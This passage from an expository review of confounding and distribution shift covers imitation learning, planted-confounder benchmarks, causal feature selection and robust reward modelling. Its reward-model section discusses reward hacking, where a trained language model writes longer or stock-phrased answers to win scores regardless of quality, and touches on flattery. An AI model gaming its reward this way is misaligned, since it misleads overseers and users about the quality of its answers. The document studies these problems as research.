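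The expert chooses between two routes. The sheltered route succeeds 75% of the time in any weather, and the exposed one succeeds only when there is no wind. Wind blows in a quarter of the demonstrations, so the exposed route also succeeds in 75% of them. The expert cannot observe the wind. It takes whichever route it is facing, which is the sheltered one two-thirds of the time. The imitator cannot see which way the expert is facing, but it has a compass that gives this direction correctly in calm weather and reverses it in wind.

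The wind is a latent common cause of the compass reading and of success. In the demonstrations the compass is a useful clue to the expert's choice. When it indicates the sheltered route, the expert takes that route 86% of the time, and when it indicates the exposed route, the expert takes that one 60% of the time. An imitator that copies the expert's most likely action will therefore follow the compass. In deployment, the wind blows three-quarters of the time:

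| Policy | Success in training conditions | Success in deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0.750 | 0.583 |
| Ignores the compass, copies the expert's frequencies | 0.750 | 0.583 |
| Ignores the compass, copies the expert's commonest choice | 0.750 | 0.750 |
| Uses the compass, copies the expert's frequencies | 0.721 | 0.517 |
| Uses the compass, copies the expert's likeliest choice | 0.688 | 0.396 |

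Under training conditions, the policies that use the compass are only three and six percentage points behind the expert. A large enough test would detect these gaps, but a tester could easily attribute them to imperfect copying. In wind, the compass leads the last imitator to take the exposed route two-thirds of the time, and the imitator fails every time it does.

Every combination of goal position, compass reading and action occurs in the demonstrations, and the task has only one step, so nothing in the task is outside the training data. Tagor and colleagues prove that giving some situations more weight in training cannot help, because under any weights, following the compass is the best way to copy the expert at each reading. This rules out a family of methods designed to handle changes in how often situations occur.

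Removing the confounded input does not fix a lack of overlap either. In simulated mazes with hidden wind, Tagor and colleagues trained a simple imitator without the compass. It reached 89% of the expert's success rate in a medium maze but only 71% in a large one, where small errors accumulated and led it to places the expert had never visited.

Imitators with and without the compass earned similar rewards in the mazes while the wind kept its training distribution. After the wind changed, imitators that used the compass never reached the goal in either maze. The best imitators without it succeeded 91% of the time in the medium maze and 59% in the large one, slightly more often than the expert. Tagor and colleagues conclude that confounding "cannot be diagnosed during training". This holds for tests under unchanged wind, but a tester who could vary the wind would find the problem. Tagor and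 colleagues knew which input to leave out because they had the causal graph, which their method requires.

### What the data cannot rule out

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach proposed that if two variables are correlated, one causes the other or they have a common cause. Paul, Ferrari and colleagues (2026), in *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability*, apply this principle to models that predict age from gene activity, and add that how researchers select samples can also create a correlation. As with the three graphs that fit the ward table, we generally cannot tell from records alone which explanation is right, so a hidden confounder may remain possible. *When Shift Happens* (2025) attributes results on tabular data to such confounding.

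Paul and colleagues call generalisation to new distributions "fundamentally infeasible" when confounders are unknown. That is fair if nobody knows what the confounder is or has any variable that tracks it, but too strong if "unknown" only means unrecorded, since a good proxy can make up for a missing record.

Another response is to make predictions for several possible confounders. *A Causal Bootstrap for Diverse Image Generation under Unobserved Confounding* (2026) does this for images of digits whose colours depend on a planted confounder. Different settings of the method produced different distributions for the confounder. The paper treats all of them as compatible with the data, but none matched the planted one. *Predictive posteriors under hidden confounding* (García Meixide and Ríos Insua, 2025) attaches a measure of uncertainty to predictions for unseen environments, partly because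 an earlier version of the method could not always identify a single answer.

Data can still expose some false assumptions. A pneumonia rate of −17% rules out label shift in hospital B, and Rahiminasab and colleagues use the variation in proxies between sources to check whether the sources are diverse enough. But passing these checks does not establish that Z is the only hidden variable that may change, or that it will take only values seen in training. If a new hospital opened a respiratory clinic unlike either ward, the training data would contain no patients from it to reweight. A developer who claims robustness to a changing confounder has to assume that this will not happen, and should include that assumption when stating the deployment setting.

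## Experiments that plant a confounder and then change it

Researchers can test part of a robustness claim by changing the confounding themselves. They choose a recorded confounder and select training data in which that confounder predicts the label. After training a model on these data, they weaken, remove or reverse the link in the test data and measure how much worse the model does.

Researchers usually plant the link by discarding records. For example, they make a disease look more common in one ward by dropping some of that ward's healthy patients. The images within each combination of ward and diagnosis stay the same, so any drop in performance beyond chance variation must come from the changed link. A real move to another hospital changes many things at once, which makes it harder to tell which of them caused a drop. Zech and colleagues used this design when they built artificial cohorts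 that split the same number of pneumonia cases differently between two institutions.

The design shows how a model responds to a known change, but not whether that change happens when the model is in use. For example, an experiment could show that the accuracy of the classifier that reads the scanner's mark drops from 74% to 26% when two wards swap scanners, but a buyer still wouldn't know whether any hospital has swapped them. The design also covers only confounders that someone has thought of and recorded.

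### Confounding shift in text

Virgile Landeiro and Aron Culotta developed this kind of test for text classifiers in 2016. They later used the name "confounding shift" for a change in the link between a confounder and the label. Their remedy, backdoor adjustment, predicts the label with

Σ P(Y given X, Z = z) × P(Z = z),

where the sum runs over the values of the confounder Z. The model takes the confounder as an additional input during training. In use, it makes one prediction for each possible value and averages them, weighting each value by how common it was in the training data. Nobody needs to know the confounder's value for a new case.

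These weights also gave a pneumonia rate of 0.5 when somebody stamped the mark on every image. Suppose a classifier is given both the mark and the lung shadow. Its adjusted prediction still depends on the shadow but no longer on the mark. For a patient with the shadow, the probability of pneumonia is 97% in the emergency ward and 67% elsewhere, so the adjusted prediction is 82% whether or not the mark is present.

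### Provenance shift

*DeconDTN-Toolkit* turns this approach into a standard set of tests for when the confounder is the source of a text, such as the hospital a clinical note came from. In its causal graph, the source Z is a common cause of the text X and the label Y. A provenance shift occurs when P(Y | Z) differs between training and use while the graph stays the same.

One example is a system that detects mentions of drug abuse in notes from two sites. The first site selects training notes that are likely to contain such mentions. Once the system is in use, that site sends notes from its ordinary patients. These mention drug abuse less often, so the system overestimates how common the mentions are.

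If we treat the ward as the source, hospital C from the ward example has undergone a provenance shift, because its pneumonia rates are 0.2 in the emergency ward and 0.8 elsewhere, the reverse of the original hospital's. Hospital B has not, because only its mix of patients changed. The toolkit measures the link between source and label by dividing the label's rate in one source by its rate in the other and taking the base-10 logarithm, which gives 0.6 for the original hospital and −0.6 for hospital C.

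For features that the label does not influence, such as the mark, the prediction splits into two parts:

P(Y given features) = Σ P(Y given Z) × P(Z given features).

The second factor is the model's ability to recognise the source. In hospital C the mark identifies the ward as reliably as it did in the original hospital, but the correct probability of pneumonia given the mark is now 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.26 instead of 0.74. The model's predictions are wrong because it still recognises the ward from the mark but applies the original hospital's pneumonia rates.

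A predictor is counterfactually invariant if its output would stay the same if the source were different. The toolkit's main proposition is that such a predictor's expected error stays constant under any change in P(Y given Z), where Y is the label and Z is the source, as long as the overall rate of Y does not change. The proof resembles Makar and D'Amour's argument about separation, because invariance in these settings makes predictions independent of the source among cases with the same label. Suppose a classifier catches 80% of positive notes and wrongly flags 10% of negative ones at both sites. If half of all notes are positive, its error is 15% no matter how the positive notes are divided between the sites. If 80% of all notes are positive, its error rises to 18%.

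The proof needs only this independence, not full invariance. Full invariance fits the graph badly because, as with the ward and the lung shadow, a different source could mean a different label and therefore a different text. For tasks where the text causes the label, the proposition explicitly assumes that changing the source would not change the label. The drug abuse example avoids this problem because the link between source and label comes from how people selected the notes.

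### What the toolkit's tests found

The experiments used the language model BERT on six tasks. In the training data, one label applied to 80% of one group and 20% of the other. The test data reversed this link. In both datasets, half the examples had each label and half came from each group. The researchers chose each method's settings using data with the original link, so no method was tuned to the reversed data.

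The scores below are worst-group accuracies after the reversal, meaning the accuracy in the group where the model did worst. CDANN trains a network to prevent an adversary that also receives the label from predicting the group. Balancing here means discarding training records.

| Task | Planted confounder | Ordinary training | CDANN | Invariant risk minimisation | Balancing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
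| Drug abuse in clinical notes | Institution | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| Death in hospital | Route of admission | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.47 |
| Hate speech | Source of the text | 0.51 | 0.45 | 0.51 | 0.61 |
| Death in hospital | Sex | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.51 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | Fiction or not | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.63 |
| Toxic comments | Mention of Black identity | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.72 |

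Among the 18 methods compared, balancing came first or joint first on five of the six tasks. On the sentence task, it came just behind LISA, which blends pairs of training examples. But even the best methods did worse than a coin toss at predicting death when the confounder was the route of admission. None reached 0.5, while a coin toss would be right half the time in every group.

The experiment's design favours balancing, because the researchers created the correlation between group and label by discarding records according to both, and balancing reverses that selection. Schrouff and colleagues found that balancing could fail when the correlation had other origins. The toolkit's results are therefore good evidence for balancing when the correlation comes from how people selected the data, and weaker evidence otherwise.

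The poor results of invariant risk minimisation are also unsurprising. The method is designed to find features that imply the same probability of the label in every source. The lung shadow satisfies the independence that the proposition needs, but with the wards as sources, the method would treat it as unstable because it implies different probabilities of pneumonia in the two wards. CDANN trains the network towards the right independence, but on average it did no better than ordinary training. This counts against the training method rather than the proposition, since the network may never have achieved the independence.

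Backdoor adjustment was not designed for neural networks trained end to end, and it has not worked well with them. With its default settings, it did worse than ordinary training on three of the five tasks reported, including drug abuse, where it scored 0.52. It did better than ordinary training when the confounder was sex, scoring 0.39 against 0.28.

The researchers also tested ordinary models under a range of link strengths between the two extremes. On the first three tasks, the strength of the link explained 86%, 94% and 97% of the variation in worst-group accuracy, whereas accuracy under the training link was a poor predictor. They suggest fitting a line to this relationship before release, then monitoring the link in incoming data to estimate the system's performance.

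The line is useful, but the design almost guarantees something like it. Discarding records changes how common each combination of group and label is without changing how well a finished model handles it. If a model is right on 90% of one site's negative notes and 40% of its positive ones, its accuracy there is 80% when a fifth of the notes are positive and 50% when four-fifths are. Monitoring the link also requires labels for the new data, and anyone who has those labels can measure accuracy directly.

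### Planted links in clinical data and photographs

An earlier test on intensive care records suggests that the strength of the planted link matters a great deal. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues, 2021) compared ordinary training with seven methods designed for new environments. The models were trained to predict death in hospital using records from three US regions, then tested on records from the South.

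In one experiment, the researchers added a variable that copied the correct answer but was sometimes wrong. Its error rate differed between the training regions and was always 90% in the South:

| Error rates of the planted variable in training | AUC of ordinary training | Best AUC among the other seven methods |
|---|---|---|
| 0%, 10% and 20% | 0.305 | 0.400 |
| 20%, 30% and 40% | 0.694 | 0.726 |
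| 40%, 50% and 60% | 0.865 | 0.872 |

Without the planted variable, a model trained the ordinary way scored 0.879. The special methods clearly helped only when the variable was nearly identical to the label, and even then the resulting models ranked patients worse than chance.

Choosing the settings using data from a less misleading environment helped far more than changing the training method. The scores in the table come from models selected on held-out patients from the training regions. When Zhang and colleagues instead selected models on a separate set of patients for whom the variable was wrong half the time, the score for ordinary training rose from 0.305 to 0.678 in the most extreme case. The best special method, invariant risk minimisation, reached 0.733.

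In another experiment, they discarded records to link death with sex. In the records they kept from the training regions, 60% to 80% of the men died, compared with 5% to 15% of the women. In those from the South, 10% of the men and 50% of the women died. A model trained the ordinary way scored 0.766 without the patient's sex as an input and 0.652 with it, and the other methods did not do consistently better. Blaas and colleagues had found that including an attribute can protect a model, but they held the rate of disease at each level of the attribute fixed. Here the death rate for each sex changed between regions, so including sex exposed the model to the shift.

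Without a planted link, none of the seven methods consistently beat ordinary training on chest X-rays from a new hospital. Zhang and colleagues suggest that planted correlations are simpler than real ones, because a model often has only one variable to avoid. The researchers can also make the training environments differ enough to reveal the problem. A third experiment added noise correlated with death to patients' recorded weight. Widening the difference between the training regions raised the AUC of ordinary training from 0.388 to 0.556.

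Special methods do somewhat better on images. *Spawrious* (Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues, 2023) used an image generator to produce about 152,000 pictures of four dog breeds against six backgrounds. In one version, 97% of the bulldogs in one training environment and 87% in the other stood in a jungle, and the rest stood on a beach. In the test images, every bulldog stood on a mountain, where most of the dachshunds had stood in training.

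In this version, a small network with ordinary training classified 65.7% of the test images correctly, and the best special method classified 72.6% correctly. In a harder version, where two breeds exchanged backgrounds with the other two, the scores were 47.0% and 58.3%. The best method in both versions makes the network's features follow the same distribution in each training environment. Invariant risk minimisation did worse than ordinary training in both.

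Lynch and colleagues set the difficulty levels by how badly ordinary training did on different combinations of breeds and backgrounds. The hard versions show that such failures are possible, but their scores don't estimate how large a typical failure is.

### Deleting causal parents

Another way to plant a confounder is to hide a recorded variable. Malarkkan, Ying and colleagues (2026) did this to test *CAFE*, a system for automated feature engineering, which builds new inputs from existing ones, for example by dividing one column by another. CAFE first estimates a causal graph and sorts the inputs into direct causes of the target, indirect causes and others. It then favours combinations of the causes, but can choose other combinations when they predict better.

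The researchers took a synthetic dataset with a known causal graph, modeled on industrial data about making materials, and deleted some of the target's causal parents. With one parent missing, CAFE's performance fell by 2.1%, and it kept a 4.3% advantage over GRFG, a similar system without causal guidance. With three missing, the advantage shrank to 1.2%. The complete figures are confidential, so readers can't easily judge whether the 1.2% advantage is more than noise.

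Deleting a parent creates a hidden confounder only if that parent also influences, or shares a cause with, another variable still in the data. Deleting the ward in the ward example creates one. Deleting a cause that affects only the target makes the target harder to predict but adds no confounding. The test therefore mixes confounding with missing information. Deletion by itself also doesn't change any link between training and use, so it tests whether CAFE copes with an incomplete graph rather than whether it withstands a shift.

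In a second test, Malarkkan and colleagues did change a mechanism. They altered the coefficients that relate the target to its parents by 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. CAFE kept its advantage at 0.1 and 0.3 but lost it at 0.5. The classifier that uses the ward showed the same weakness at hospital C.

They also tested whether it mattered that the groups were causal, or only that there were groups. Causal groups improved performance by 5% to 12% over random groups of the same sizes, while groups based on correlation improved it by 2% to 6%. This control is more informative about causal guidance than the deletion test, because only the grouping differs between versions.

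### Reward models

Planted tests are also useful for reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. A reward model usually learns from pairs of answers to the same prompt, each labeled with the answer people preferred. If people preferred the longer answer in 80% of pairs, a reward model can be right 80% of the time by scoring answers on length alone. A language model trained to earn high scores will then write longer answers, whether or not they are better, which researchers call reward hacking. Training causes part of this distribution shift, because it pushes the language model toward answers that the reward model scores too highly.

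*RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) represents the problem as a graph. The prompt and the two answers determine a quality signal S, which reflects how well each answer meets the needs of the prompt. The answers alone determine an artefact A, such as their length, bold type or a stock phrase. S influences the preference, and A may too. Even if it doesn't, A can correlate with the preference, because the answers are a common cause of A and S. When A and S are perfectly correlated, no amount of ordinary preference data can show whether A influences the preference.

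To fix this, Liu and colleagues added pairs that contain answers to other prompts. If only one answer belongs to the prompt, it is labeled the winner, and if neither does, the pair is labeled a tie. For example, when the prompt asks for a recipe, a short answer about cooking beats a long, well-formatted answer about tax law. They then removed most of the pairs that an ordinary reward model already judged correctly, which left 2.4 million training examples, compared with 700,000 originally.

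They tested both reward models on RewardBench, which measures how often a model prefers the better of two answers:

| Type of prompt | Ordinary reward model | With added pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 97.77% | 96.51% |
| Hard chat | 51.54% | 65.57% |
| Safety | 78.54% | 83.90% |
| Reasoning | 94.58% | 90.62% |
| Average | 80.61% | 84.15% |

Liu and colleagues suggest that artefacts matter less in mathematics and coding. That would explain why the method did not help with reasoning, but not why it did harm.

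They then used each reward model to train a language model. The new one reduced the average answer length from 2,416 characters to 1,723. The share of answers that beat GPT-4's rose only from 41.1% to 43.3%, but with a correction for length it rose from 33.5% to 52.5%, so most of the measured gain depends on accepting that correction. ODIN, an older method that separates only length from quality, scored 37.1% without the correction and 48.3% with it.

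Liu and colleagues planted the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" in a tenth of the preferred answers in the training data. They then generated 8 or 64 new answers to each prompt, added the phrase to some at random, and had each reward model pick the best. The phrase influenced the new model's choices less than the ordinary model's. Adding the phrase at random breaks its link with quality but does not reverse it. A language model in training could create a worse case by learning to use the phrase mainly on poor answers, which would reverse the link.

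Liu and colleagues also state as a proposition that training on the added pairs removes the arrow from the artefact to the preference. This is too strong. A reward model could always prefer an answer on the right topic, declare a tie if neither answer is, and pick the longer one if both are. It would judge every added pair correctly, and it would also be right on about 60% of the original pairs, because the preferred answer was longer in about that share of them. The added pairs make it harder to score well by length alone, but they mainly train the model to recognise relevance, and they don't prevent it from using length to choose between two relevant answers.

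What the arrow represents is also open to question. If people favour longer answers, length influences their preferences, so the correlation isn't spurious as a description of what people prefer. Removing it is then a decision about what the reward model should reward.

*Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) distinguishes methods that weaken the influence of spurious attributes, such as RRM, from those that strengthen the influence of relevant ones, such as CROME. CROME, introduced in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025), creates training examples by altering the attributes that should affect the reward. The 2026 paper's graph adds a variable for the human intention contained in the prompt, and treats artefacts as independent of both the prompt and that intention.

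Flattery only partly fits these graphs. Opening every answer with "Great question!" is an artefact as the graphs define it, because it doesn't depend on the prompt. Agreeing with an opinion that the user has just expressed does depend on the prompt, so it would count as part of the quality signal in Liu and colleagues' graph. Their added pairs would do little to discourage it, because an answer that agrees with the user is usually on topic and would beat an answer taken from another prompt.

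A user's aim can act as a confounder because it affects both how they word a prompt and which answer they prefer. Suppose that learners and professional programmers sometimes type the same question about code. Learners prefer the longer of two answers 90% of the time, and professionals 20% of the time. If 80% of the people who type the question are learners, the longer answer wins 76% of comparisons. In a product where only 10% of them are learners, it wins 27%.

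A reward model trained on the first group would favour the wrong answer for most people in the second, even if it had learned the first group's preferences perfectly. Removing the influence of length would not solve this, because one kind of user prefers longer answers and the other prefers shorter ones. Adding a variable for the intention contained in the prompt would not help either when the prompts are identical. The reward model would need some other proxy for the user's aim, such as their earlier messages.

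## Comparisons across real populations

By comparing real populations, researchers can study changes that actually happened instead of ones they introduced themselves. They can also test the popular advice, drawn from causal theory, to train a model only on the causes of the target.

Ordinary training has long been hard to beat in such comparisons. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared nine training methods on seven datasets, each with several environments. Carefully tuned ordinary training did as well as the best methods designed for new environments. *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (Nastl and Hardt, 2024) varied the inputs as well as the training method. It tested whether a model given only the causes of its target predicts better in a new population than one given all the available inputs.

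### Sixteen tasks and three sets of features

They used 16 yes-or-no prediction tasks on data about health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. Each dataset came with a division into environments. Five of the tasks show the range:

| Task | Training environments | New environment | All features | Arguably causal | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High income | Eight US regions | New England | 23 | 15 | 4 |
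| Diabetes | White people | People of other races | 25 | 17 | 4 |
| Hypertension | Underweight or normal weight | Overweight or obese | 18 | 14 | 5 |
| Unemployment | High school diploma or more | No diploma | 26 | 21 | 11 |
| Death in hospital | Other insurance or none | Medicare | 7,491 | 1,445 | 5 |

Nastl and Hardt classified features using published research, government sources and advice from a medical practitioner. They called a feature causal if it almost certainly influences the target and it is hard to argue that the target influences it. The wider "arguably causal" set adds features that probably influence the target but may also be influenced by it, and features whose influence on the target is plausible but uncertain. They called a feature anti-causal if the target almost certainly influences it and the reverse is hard to argue.

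For diabetes, the causal features are sex, education, marital status and past smoking. Obesity, diet and exercise are only arguably causal, because people often change their habits after a diagnosis. High blood pressure, high cholesterol, heart disease and strokes are anti-causal. The causal features alone probably leave out some real causes, so a wider set that includes the arguably causal ones is needed as a check.

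For each set of features, Nastl and Hardt trained 12 kinds of model, or 23 where there were enough training environments for methods that need more than one. These included tree-based models such as XGBoost, several neural networks and five causal methods. They tried 50 settings of each and chose among them by accuracy on held-out data from the training environments, without using data from the new environment.

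They then measured accuracy in the new environment and the shift gap, which is

accuracy in the new environment − accuracy in the training environments.

A model whose accuracy falls from 85% to 77% has a shift gap of −8 percentage points. A small gap means little unless the accuracy is also good.

### All features did better than causal features

In all 16 tasks, models using all the features had the highest accuracy in both the training and the new environments, allowing for sampling error. Models using the wider causal set did at least as well as those using the narrow one in every task. In seven tasks, models using only the narrow set did little more than predict the most common answer for everyone.

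Using only causal features did not generally reduce the shift gap either. In seven tasks, the gap was significantly smaller with all features than with the narrow set. The narrow set had the smaller gap only for deaths in hospital, because its model predicted the most common answer. In 15 tasks, the gaps for all features and for the wider set were indistinguishable.

The size of the advantage varied a lot. For income, accuracy in New England ranged from roughly 60% to 80%, and using all features gave the highest accuracy. For diabetes, accuracy in the new environment stayed between about 82% and 84%. Balanced accuracy, which weights people with and without diabetes equally, was below 60% there, so even the best model was poor at finding cases, and the task provides little evidence for one theory over another.

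Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025) reran eight of the tasks in *When Shift Happens* and measured average accuracy in the new environments. The methods they tested included Group DRO, which minimises the error in the worst training group, and V-REx, which penalises differences in error between environments.

| Method | Causal | Arguably causal | All features |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 69.9% | 76.7% | 77.0% |
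| Neural network | 69.7% | 73.8% | 73.3% |
| Group DRO | 69.6% | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| Invariant risk minimisation | 61.2% | 63.0% | 64.9% |
| V-REx | 56.6% | 63.5% | 63.1% |

With XGBoost, accuracy fell by 11.3 points in the new environment when the model used the narrow causal set, and by 8.2 points when it used all features. But the wider causal set did slightly better than all features for three of the five methods. These averages don't overturn Nastl and Hardt's original result, because they come from randomly chosen settings, whereas Nastl and Hardt compared tuned models. The averages do suggest that most of the loss comes from discarding uncertain causes, and that discarding features that are clearly not causes makes much less difference.

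### Effects of the target, causal methods and causal discovery

Five of the tasks had anti-causal features. Used alone, these features did no better in the training environments than always predicting the most common answer, and in two tasks they did extremely badly in the new environment. Yet adding them to the causal features improved accuracy in the new environment in all five tasks.

Unemployment shows why this can happen. Its anti-causal features include the number of weeks a person worked in the past year. Being out of work reduces that number whether or not someone finished high school, so the link is likely to hold in both groups.

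Eight tasks had enough data from several environments for invariant risk minimisation and the other causal methods. None of these methods improved on a standard model trained on the arguably causal features. Nastl and Hardt suggest that the methods may have found a representation much like the hand-picked causes, or that they may predict poorly.

Algorithms that search for causes in the data were no more helpful. Invariant causal prediction, which reports the inputs that belong to every invariant subset, was practical on six tasks. On four it rejected every subset as not invariant, and on one it found no causes. On the sixth task, predicting unemployment, it returned two features: a person's relationship to the head of the household and whether the person had worked in the previous week. The second is an effect of unemployment. The method's guarantee does not cover hidden confounding, which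 nobody can rule out here.

Some of the causal labels were bound to be wrong, so Nastl and Hardt repeated the comparison after removing causal features one at a time, and after adding single features to the wider set. In 14 tasks they also tried 500 random subsets of the features. Subsets clearly beat the full set in only one task, which was predicting whether a pupil would answer a question correctly in an online learning program. The models for that task did better at new schools without the feature that recorded which skill the question tested.

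The skill being tested is among the clearest causes of a right or wrong answer in the study. The mix of skills differed greatly between schools, so one possible explanation is that the new schools often practised skills that were rare in training, for which the models had learned unreliable rules. Using a correctly identified cause can still make predictions worse when the training data cover its values poorly.

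### Which assumptions the comparison tests

Nastl and Hardt write that their findings "don't contradict the theory", and they think its assumptions are unlikely to hold for data of this kind. The theorem that predicting from causal parents is minimax optimal assumes that the recorded features include all of the target's causal parents, and that the target's own mechanism stays the same across environments. Its guarantee is for the worst case over an unlimited range of changes to the inputs.

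Several tasks violate the second condition by design. In the hypertension task, the environments are categories of body mass index, and obesity raises blood pressure. Body mass index is not a feature in this task, so the probability of hypertension given the recorded causes should differ between the environments. The unemployment task has the same problem, since education separates the environments and also affects a person's chance of having a job.

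The third condition matters because each task reports a single test environment, or several pooled together. Such a test covers only one of the possible changes, which may be far from the worst. In the blood pressure example, the causal coefficient beat ordinary regression only after the variance of salt intake more than tripled. Nastl and Hardt found something similar in simulations with a known graph. Models using all features did best unless the shift was strong and affected only the anti-causal features, in which case models using only causal features did better.

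This may not surprise social scientists, because a causal effect can differ in size from one place to another. Nastl and Hardt cite evidence that smaller classes improved teaching outcomes in Tennessee but had much less effect in California.

They also suggest why using all the features works so well. If every environment is a positive reweighting of every other, they write, the most accurate classifier for one is also the most accurate for the rest. This is true when the weights depend only on the inputs, because P(Y given X) then stays the same, but it is false in general. Hospital A, with its portable scanners mainly in the ordinary wards, is a positive reweighting of the original hospital, yet the mark is a sign of pneumonia in the original hospital and of its absence in Hospital A. So the suggestion explains the results only if the tasks involve mostly covariate shift.

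Nastl and Hardt released the first version of the study in February 2024 under the title *Predictors from causal features do not generalize better to new domains*, and its abstract advised practitioners without qualification to use all available features. The final version turned the title into a question and limited the advice to "these datasets", narrower wording that fits the evidence better.

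### Causes whose relation to the target changed

Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, re-examined the three tasks where using all features had the largest advantage: income, public health insurance and voting. Nastl and Hardt had measured how much each feature's relation to the target changed between environments, but only after running their experiments. Machlanski and colleagues coloured the charts of these measurements by causal label.

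Many of the features with the largest changes were ones that Nastl and Hardt had classed as causal or arguably causal. These included race and place of birth for income, and age, difficulty seeing, cognitive difficulty and total income for public health insurance. Many features outside the causal sets hardly changed at all. Machlanski and colleagues conclude that either some features were misclassified or there were unrecorded confounders, and that a model with all the features benefits from the stable ones.

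This observation is useful, but it doesn't show that the labels were wrong. The charts take one feature at a time, whereas under the theory only the target's relation to all its causal parents together has to stay the same. Suppose that smoking and mining each add 40 percentage points to a 10% risk of lung disease. In a region where half of the smokers are miners, 70% of smokers have the disease, compared with 50% in a region with no miners. The relation between smoking and disease differs between the regions even though the mechanism is the same. The measure also has no common scale. For whole datasets, its value is 1.4 for income and more than 13 million for unemployment, so comparing bar heights is risky.

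Machlanski and colleagues also built an artificial case in which the causal feature wins. They generated the target as

y = a × x + s × (b · r) + noise,

where x is the causal feature, r is a list of non-causal features with weights b, and s sets the strength of their link with the target. They trained with s = 1. When s was still 1 in the test data, the model with all features did better. When they reversed the link by setting s to −1, the model that used only x did better.

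Suppose there is a single non-causal feature, a and b are 1, and x, r and the noise are independent with variance 1. The model with both features learns a weight of 1 for each, so its expected squared error is (1 − s)² + 1. The model with only x has an expected squared error of s² + 1.

| Strength s in the new environment | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error with both features | 1.00 | 1.25 | 2.00 | 5.00 |
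| Error with the causal feature only | 2.00 | 1.25 | 1.00 | 2.00 |

The causal feature predicts better once the spurious correlation has lost more than half of its strength. If a move to another population weakens that correlation only slightly, the model that uses it will still perform better.

However, the calculation doesn't depend on x being a cause. If we read the equation as structural, r also causes y, and changing s changes the mechanism that produces y. The example shows the value of using a feature whose relation to the target is stable, but it can't resolve the disputed question of whether causes are stable more often than other features, because the equation makes x stable by assumption.

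### Shifts in hidden confounding

Reddy and colleagues attribute the success of ordinary training to hidden confounders. They argue that when a confounder's distribution differs between environments, a model should learn relations specific to each environment rather than one invariant relation.

Their argument uses mutual information, written I(A; B), which is the average number of bits that knowing A provides about B. It is zero if the two are independent. Let φ(X) be the features that a model extracts from the inputs, Ŷ its prediction and E the environment. Reddy and colleagues assume that a hidden variable U influences both the inputs and the target, that environments differ in the distribution of U, and that either the inputs cause the target or the target causes the inputs. Their central proposition is then

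I(Y; Ŷ) = I(φ(X); Y given E) − I(φ(X); Y given Ŷ).

The left side measures how informative the predictions are. On the right, the first term measures how informative the features are within each environment, and the second measures the information that the final prediction does not use. If the equation holds, more informative predictions require features that are more informative within environments, or a model that leaves less of their information unused.

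The proof does not establish this in general. When the inputs cause the target, it relies on two inequalities:

- I(φ(X); E given Y) ≥ I(φ(X); E)
- I(Y; E) ≥ I(Y; E given φ(X))

By the rules for mutual information, the upper one means that knowing the environment never makes the features less informative about the target, and the lower one means that it never makes them more informative. Both can hold only when knowing the environment does not change how informative the features are. The proof for the other causal direction has the same flaw.

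The equation fails in a small example. Suppose that all patients in the south have a severe strain of a disease and all patients in the north have a mild one, but nobody records the strain. Doctors give a drug to 80% of patients with the severe strain and 20% of the others. In the north, 90% of treated patients and 60% of untreated ones recover. In the south, the figures are 40% and 10%. The drug therefore helps patients in both regions, and the strain confounds treatment with recovery. But with equal numbers of patients from each region, half of the treated patients and half of the untreated ones recover. A prediction based only on the drug contains no information about recovery, so the left side of the equation is zero, while the right side is about 0.05 bits.

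The example does support a weaker version of the claim. The drug is a useful clue to anyone who knows the region, but not in a single rule applied to both regions. Reddy and colleagues illustrate this with a regression whose slope has the wrong sign when they pool the environments. Adding summary statistics of each environment's inputs, such as their average and spread, corrects the sign. A model used in a third region would still need information about which strain is common there.

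A proxy can provide that information. Reddy and colleagues also consider features that are neither causes nor effects of the target but still carry information about it once the other inputs and the environment are known. By definition, adding these features makes the inputs more informative within each environment. The paper also states that adding them always reduces how much more the environment could reveal about the target once the inputs are known, but the proof relies on what "usually" happens when one conditions on another variable. In the paper's simulation, where the hidden confounder influenced the input, the target and several proxies, each addition of proxies reduced both the prediction error and this dependence on the environment.

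That plausibly explains some of Nastl and Hardt's results. Removing a feature such as the survey year, the state or the hospital sometimes lowered accuracy in the new environment, and these features could stand in for unrecorded economic conditions or differences between patients. It does not explain why anti-causal features helped, since the definition excludes effects of the target.

The evidence for hidden confounding in the real data is weaker. Reddy and colleagues estimated how much the environment reveals about the target once all the inputs are known, and got between 1.88 and 2.13 bits in seven of the eight tasks. These estimates can't be right, because a yes-or-no target contains at most one bit of information. Even a correct estimate would not identify a confounder, since the environment can also change the target's mechanism directly, as when states set different eligibility rules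 for food stamps. Reddy and colleagues asked the language model GPT-4o to suggest candidate confounders, but it can't confirm that its suggestions are correct.

### Whether benchmarks contain the relevant shifts

Another reply is that the test data are poorly chosen. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that many popular benchmarks lack the kind of shift that would lower the accuracy of a model that uses spurious correlations. Such a benchmark will favour ordinary training whatever the merits of the alternatives.

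Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues propose a check based on a pattern called "accuracy on the line". Researchers look for the pattern by training many models and plotting each one's accuracy in the training environments against its accuracy in a new environment. On most popular benchmarks, models with higher accuracy in the training environments also tend to have higher accuracy in the new one. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues derive conditions under which a shift can reliably show whether models rely on spurious correlations, and they show that a strong positive relationship between the two accuracies should not appear when those conditions hold.

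In the two-feature regression, for example, models can give the non-causal feature a weight between 0 and 1, and a higher weight always lowers the training error. If the feature's link to the outcome is equally strong in the new environment, a higher weight lowers the error there too, so the models that did best in training also do best there. If the link has vanished or reversed, a higher weight raises the error, and the models that did best in training do worst. Leaving the feature out can improve a model's benchmark score only in the second case.

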